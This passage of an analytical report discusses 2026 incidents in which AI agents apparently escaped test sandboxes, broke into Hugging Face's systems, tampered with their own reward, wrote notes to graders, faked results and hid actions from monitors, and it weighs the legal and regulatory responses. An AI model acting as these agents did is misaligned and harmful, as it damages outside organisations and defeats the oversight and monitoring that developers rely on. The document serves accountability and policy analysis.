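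OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of a remedy aimed at a model. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The model had done poorly in alignment tests. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that it was more prone to deception than its predecessors and more likely to go beyond its task. A better sandbox would not have solved either problem for customers using the model outside a laboratory.

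Changes to training are harder to classify, because a flaw in the training environment can change how the model itself behaves. Anthropic demonstrated this by deliberately training a model on 80 of its own training environments with flaws that let a model cheat. In later simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several publicly available Claude models, did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that flawed training tasks can make a model willing to do harm well beyond those tasks. Because another AI model made up the results of every action, the simulations cannot establish how successful the attacks would be in reality.

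Repairing the tasks then protects the next model but leaves the habit in the model that already learned it. Anthropic avoided this problem in February while training Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, so the company threw away three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy. Going back to an earlier copy only works if somebody notices the habit early enough.

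### The cost of getting it wrong

A laboratory that treats an agent's behaviour purely as an accident may repair the sandbox without changing the disposition behind the behaviour. Anthropic built a test that imitates the Mythos 5 incident, using a task that can't be solved within the permitted limits. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is unsure how worrying the 30% is. Mythos 5 is harder to excuse in this way, because when Anthropic replayed the original incident with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged the possible harm more often but largely carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

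In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Ajeya Cotra says that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle". She expects agents to be much more capable in six months, and if their motivations stay the same, they will try their hardest to find the remaining holes. This is a good argument against relying on sandboxes alone, but basic repairs are still worth making. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the models used an internet connection that was already open, and closing it would not have required outsmarting them.

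The opposite mistake is to blame the model and leave a faulty system unrepaired. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abort its task with a command that Anthropic had misconfigured. If the company had only retired that model, the command would still have been broken for the next model given an impossible task. Likewise, locking away OpenAI's main July model a week earlier would not have stopped the agents that used the leftover keys on 19 July, because they ran on a different model.

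Withdrawing a model can also make it harder to find out whether it was to blame, as METR discovered when it could not run the main July model. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with permission to run the models and analyse their training data. OpenAI has kept its model in restricted storage, so it could still allow such an investigation in a properly sealed setting.

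Wrongly shelving a model is easier to undo than wrongly trusting one. A laboratory can take a model out of storage, but it cannot take back private data that its agents have copied from another company. This is a reason to suspect the model when the evidence is unclear, as long as the laboratory also repairs the barriers.

In the earlier example, the expected number of breaches in 10,000 runs was 50. Making the barriers independent again would reduce this to one. Training that stopped nine out of ten agents from looking for a way out would reduce it to five, and both measures together would reduce it to 0.1. The laboratory could take both measures without first deciding whether it was dealing with an accident or an agent.

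However, the figure of 0.1 depends on the assumption that the agents still searching after the training are no better than the others at getting past the barriers. That assumption would be wrong if the training had mostly taught agents to avoid being caught, which is the danger Cotra sees in using monitors during training. Anthropic considered this risk when it added a monitor to its training runs, and modified the monitor to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it. To find out whether such a precaution has worked, a developer needs a second check that was not used in the training.

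## Who is responsible, and how does the law class such events?

A laboratory can repair its sandbox and retrain its model without deciding whether the incident was an accident or the act of an agent. Courts and legislators are less free to leave that question open, because which legal rules apply depends on how the event is described. The companies that describe it first also have an interest in which description people accept.

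### Who benefits from the word "agent"?

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, thinks the headlines about rogue machines were wrong about the attack on Hugging Face. In her interview for the AI Now Institute, she blames the attack on OpenAI "sidelining very basic engineering practices" that she says would have prevented it. She also thinks talk of autonomy or intent helps the company by removing the blame and making the models look "extremely powerful and unstoppable".

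In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, an article for the law and national security website Lawfare, the law professor Klonick (2026) argues that OpenAI's July apology "doubles as an advertisement". She says it described models capable and persistent enough to fight their way out, rather than a badly configured sandbox. OpenAI was expected to go public soon, and it had enrolled Hugging Face in a programme that offers the same models for defence. Klonick doesn't accuse OpenAI of staging the attack. She borrows the word "criti-hype" from the historian Lee Vinsel, who uses it for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about its products.

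She worries most that lawmakers who accept the story of an overpowering machine will require a kill switch, when the problem was that the company had disabled its own safeguards and no outsider was overseeing its tests. Bad rules are also hard to remove once companies have built their procedures around them, as with cookie notices on websites.

OpenAI's technical report, published four weeks after Klonick wrote, supports much of what she says about the engineering. The company had monitors that it did not use on these tests, and it let a run continue after the June alert. But her conclusion that "someone left the door open" fits Anthropic's incidents better than OpenAI's, where the agents found a new way out after staff had closed the old one. The August report is also poor advertising for OpenAI, since it describes two months of missed warnings.

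Khlaaf's first point is weaker than her second because it assumes that a company is less to blame if its system has goals, which doesn't follow. A man who knows his dog bites and leaves the gate open can't excuse himself by saying the dog chose to bite. OpenAI chose the rewards, switched off the filters and launched the runs. If its training produced a misaligned system, OpenAI may have been at fault both for building it and for running it unwatched.

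Lemieux and Abouzeid reach a similar position by drawing on the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who held that an artificial agent can be the source of an action without being morally responsible for it. Lemieux and Abouzeid assign the system no duty of prevention, because it controls none of the conditions that produced its conduct. Retraining a model to stop safely is therefore the developer's duty, even though people describe it as correcting the model.

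Khlaaf is still right that the word can mislead. Saying "the agent did it" often suggests that nobody could have foreseen what happened, which would be a real excuse if it were true.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the best-known version of this excuse in 2004. We normally hold people responsible for a machine because they control it or can foresee what it will do. A machine that learns can act on rules that nobody wrote and that its maker may be unable to predict. Matthias argued that it would then be unfair to blame the maker, and since it makes no sense to blame the machine either, nobody is responsible. He called this the responsibility gap. Samuel's checkers program already had the feature that creates this gap, because he could not predict its moves.

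In 2021 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divided the problem of responsibility into four gaps. A gap in culpability means nobody deserves the blame. A gap in moral accountability means nobody can explain their own part in the event to the people affected, and a gap in public accountability means nobody answers for it to the public. The fourth gap concerns active responsibility, the duty to prevent future harm.

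These four kinds of responsibility don't always occur together. The on-call staff who advised on 27 June that the run could continue may not be culpable, if they had no way of knowing what the agents would do next. But OpenAI has never explained the advice, so a gap in accountability remains whether or not anyone deserves blame. Lemieux and Abouzeid consider active responsibility the only one of the four that people can assign by design. OpenAI did something like this with its new rule on pausing activity after severe alerts.

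Matthias's argument depends on how unpredictable the harm was. In June, nobody could have predicted which flaw the agents would use next or which company they would enter. But staff knew that agents trained to break into software were using the package store to get into the rest of the network.

Courts often ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether anyone could have foreseen exactly how it happened. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a British case from 1963, workmen had left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A lamp fell in, and the explosion burned a boy. The House of Lords held that he could recover damages because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. A break-in at a company nobody had thought of, through a flaw nobody knew about, looks rather similar. So the responsibility gap may be real for some learning machines, but it covers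 little of what went wrong in July.

### Why computer-crime law fits badly

In a letter to Sam Altman published on 9 September (Sen. Blumenthal's office, 2026), Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote that breaking into other firms "could be considered a federal crime". The obvious statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation.

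A jury convicted Robert Morris under this act in 1990 for releasing his worm. Morris had not meant to disable thousands of machines, and he argued on appeal that prosecutors had to prove he intended the damage. The court ruled in 1991 that intending the access was enough. This reasoning doesn't apply to OpenAI's staff, since nothing in the public record suggests that any of them intended access to Hugging Face. The agents probably did intend it, by Ward and colleagues' definition, and some wrote that they had no permission. But a court can't try an AI agent, so prosecutors would have to prove that a person or a company intended the access.

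The act's offence of recklessly causing damage does not close the gap, because it applies only to somebody who gained access intentionally. Victims can sue under the act, but they must show a violation of it, and they cannot claim for the negligent design of software.

Legal scholars have proposed ways round this, and Lemieux and Abouzeid list two of them for discussion. The first treats the system as an instrument that a person uses to commit a crime, so it works only if a person wanted the crime. The second attributes an algorithm's conduct to the corporation that runs it. If courts adopted the second, calling the system an agent could make OpenAI's position worse, because evidence that the system acted purposefully might help show that the company did too.

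### Negligence and strict liability after the July attack

Suppose that Hugging Face sued OpenAI for the cost of rebuilding its systems. Under the law of negligence, it would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the loss. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a test of reasonable care in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

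*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *L* is the size of the loss, and *P* is its probability, here the part of that probability that the precaution would remove. With invented numbers, suppose that monitoring the agents' reasoning costs $100,000 and cuts the chance of a $10 million break-in from 10% to 2%. The precaution saves 0.08 × $10 million, or $800,000, so leaving it out is negligent.

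Hugging Face has a decent case on the facts. OpenAI already had such monitors, and it estimates that its current ones would have raised the alarm in time. The claim would be stronger if it focused on the restart of 7 July rather than the decision to let the June run continue, because the attack came from the later runs.

OpenAI could point out in its defense that the flaws that let the agents out were in other people's software, and that Hugging Face users had left credentials exposed. Lemieux and Abouzeid also report that Hugging Face's security system linked the first signs of the attack but failed to alert the on-call team. They warn, however, that a victim's ability to prevent a harm does not by itself create a legal duty to do so. OpenAI could also note that American courts are often reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses.

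Strict liability would make most of this argument irrelevant. Hugging Face would have to prove only that OpenAI's activity caused the harm and is of a kind the law treats as abnormally dangerous, not that OpenAI was careless. The textbook example is blasting with explosives. The parties would then dispute whether running thousands of hacking agents resembles blasting, and a court could reasonably decide that it does not, particularly if it thought that good isolation makes such tests safe.

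Strict liability also gives a careful company a financial reason to run fewer tests, while negligence does not. In the invented example, a 2% chance of a break-in remains after OpenAI has paid for the monitors, which is an expected loss of $200,000. A careful company pays for that loss only under strict liability, and the bill grows with the number of tests. This favours strict liability when a laboratory launches tens of thousands of agents at once, but the rule also penalises tests meant to discover dangerous abilities before customers do.

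Neither rule requires a finding on whether the agents had a will of their own. In negligence, however, the developer's knowledge of the agents' tendencies matters, because earlier misbehaviour makes later misbehaviour easier to foresee.

### What must a developer report?

Reporting laws have to say which events count. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. Four kinds of event qualify:

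1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or copies them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and does harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

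The first three depend on harm. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, including a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. The law also covers conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". This wording mostly removes the need to decide whether a machine can commit a crime, but theft normally requires intention, so somebody still has to decide what the hypothetical human intended.

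The attack on Hugging Face closely matches the description of the conduct, but it injured nobody and the known damage was far below $1 billion. That leaves the fourth kind, which is defined by behaviour and comes closest to inferring intent, because saying that a model used deception to subvert monitoring requires some view of what the deception was for. Lemieux and Abouzeid think nearly all the incidents they studied fall outside the law, though they leave the question to lawyers.

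The July attack is harder to classify than that suggests. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not falsified transcripts, so the exception for evaluations may not apply. OpenAI could still argue that the agents were trying to fool a grader rather than their developer, and that clumsy tampering does not show an increased risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's four incidents are easier because they caused no known injury and little damage, and the company found no attempt to evade oversight. Even the AISI agent that edited its own activity mainly deceived an outside maintainer rather than its developer.

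California does regulate the internal use of AI models in other ways, an exception to Klonick's complaint that most AI rules ignore such use. Large developers must publish how they manage the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments. But incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders can't use it to obtain any report OpenAI may have filed.

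New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, would originally have covered a model that acted autonomously without a user's request, if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. Amendments replaced this with narrower definitions close to California's and gave developers 72 hours to report.

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI explains how companies can meet the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents. The act defines these by their results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a similar definition in 2024, with a lower threshold for some kinds of harm. It classes events that could plausibly have led to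 harm separately, as "AI hazards".

| Definition | What it turns on | Attack on Hugging Face | Anthropic's four incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Harm, with one clause on deceptive behaviour | Probably outside, but arguable under the deception clause | Outside |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | Outside |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm or breach of rights | Arguable, depending on how serious the damage and the loss of private data were | Doubtful, though some involved private data |
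| OECD, "AI incident" | Harm, including to property | Inside | Inside where data or systems suffered harm, otherwise a hazard |

The OECD's definition is the broadest because it does not require a large loss and covers the development of AI as well as its use. It was written for collecting and comparing cases, where including a minor one does little harm. Legislators have more reason to define incidents narrowly when a law carries penalties. But California's main triggers depend on the size of the damage, so they may miss incidents like those of 2026, which were important mainly as warnings.

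### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives comes closer to making the system's purpose a legal test. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to shut down their systems. After a "covered incident", the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to do so, and a company that defied the order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

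The bill covers a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, Reuters, 2026) describes this instead as a risky action that the developer did not intend, and the two tests can give different answers. OpenAI plainly did not intend the break-in, but it is much harder to say whether the agents had an unintended goal or were pursuing their assigned one by forbidden means. The bill's examples include a system that subverts its monitoring or changes safety restrictions without permission, but it is unclear whether these would count if the system was pursuing its assigned goal.

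Officials would not always have to settle that question, because the bill also covers interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, and concealment of a system's actions or intentions from a monitor. Apart from the reference to intentions, these categories rely more on what investigators can observe.

The larger difficulty is that the bill's definitions exclude "red-teaming or other structured testing". Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* points out that a repeat of the July attack would not appear to trigger the emergency power. One could argue that the attack was not red-teaming, because the bill defines that as testing in a controlled environment, and the environment was no longer controlled once the agents were inside another company. But the bill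 does not define "other structured testing", which could cover the whole episode. The bill also applies only to companies that offer the system to others, and OpenAI had never released the main July model.

The bill's text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face first disclosed an attack, so the incident gave the sponsors an occasion to introduce the bill but not the idea for it. This counts against Klonick's view that hype produced the wrong bill. A shutdown requirement would also address a real weakness, since OpenAI had been slow to stop every running version of the main model's family. But the bill would require a working off switch for products and might leave out the unreleased models that needed one.

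The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Lieu wants the bill passed before the new Congress begins in January, when he joins the Democratic leadership of the House. A rival bipartisan bill, *The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), defines catastrophic risk almost as California does, by deaths or a billion dollars of damage. As introduced, it would stop states from adding new obligations on incident reporting and audits. On 19 November one of its sponsors published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand.

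### Inquiries and investigations

Members of Congress began asking OpenAI for explanations within days of its disclosure. On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) requested a briefing, partly because the company had apparently failed to detect the attack as it happened. In a letter, Rep. Casar's office asked about "potential negligence" and called for hearings and a full investigation. OpenAI answered on 31 August. In a second letter, Casar's office called the response insufficient because OpenAI had not released its logs.

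In the letter, Blumenthal asked for a list of every escape by OpenAI's agents. He cited researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The letter also shows how retelling can exaggerate agents' motives. Blumenthal described agents planning to "sacrifice" themselves as decoys to protect the wider effort, whereas METR had described agents volunteering to give up their runs to learn how a grader worked.

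The most formal inquiry is in the Senate. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 10 September that Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, had opened an investigation. He called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless", objected to the redactions in its report, and gave the company 16 questions to answer by 1 October. Chris Painter, the president of METR, submitted written testimony to the Senate on 30 September about the attack and similar incidents across the industry.

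Letters and hearings are good at establishing who knew what, but poorly suited to finding out why a model behaved as it did. METR had proposed on 28 July to investigate that question. According to The Decoder, it wanted outside researchers to establish whether particular reinforcement learning runs had strengthened the behaviour, whether it had emerged suddenly, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. METR also wanted them to judge whether the developer's planned remedy would remove the cause.

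The researchers would need to interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests ablation tests, in which a developer leaves out part of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. These tests could give much better evidence of a learned goal than reading transcripts. A full investigation might take weeks or months, so METR suggests publishing narrower findings first.

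METR and Redwood's August inquiry was very limited because OpenAI's terms excluded the training and nobody could run the main model. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* praised the investigators but criticized OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation while setting such restrictive terms. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash, and wanted the law to require it if companies refused.

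The comparison is good because the board does not need an airline's goodwill, whereas METR admitted worrying about discouraging companies from inviting investigators. American law also keeps the board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, which separates finding the cause from deciding who pays. The reader proposed that the duty to submit apply only above a fixed level of severity. If legislators measured severity only by deaths or dollars, as California mostly does, the July attack might not have qualified. A threshold based on conduct, such as any unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems, would have covered the attack before anyone decided what the agents wanted.
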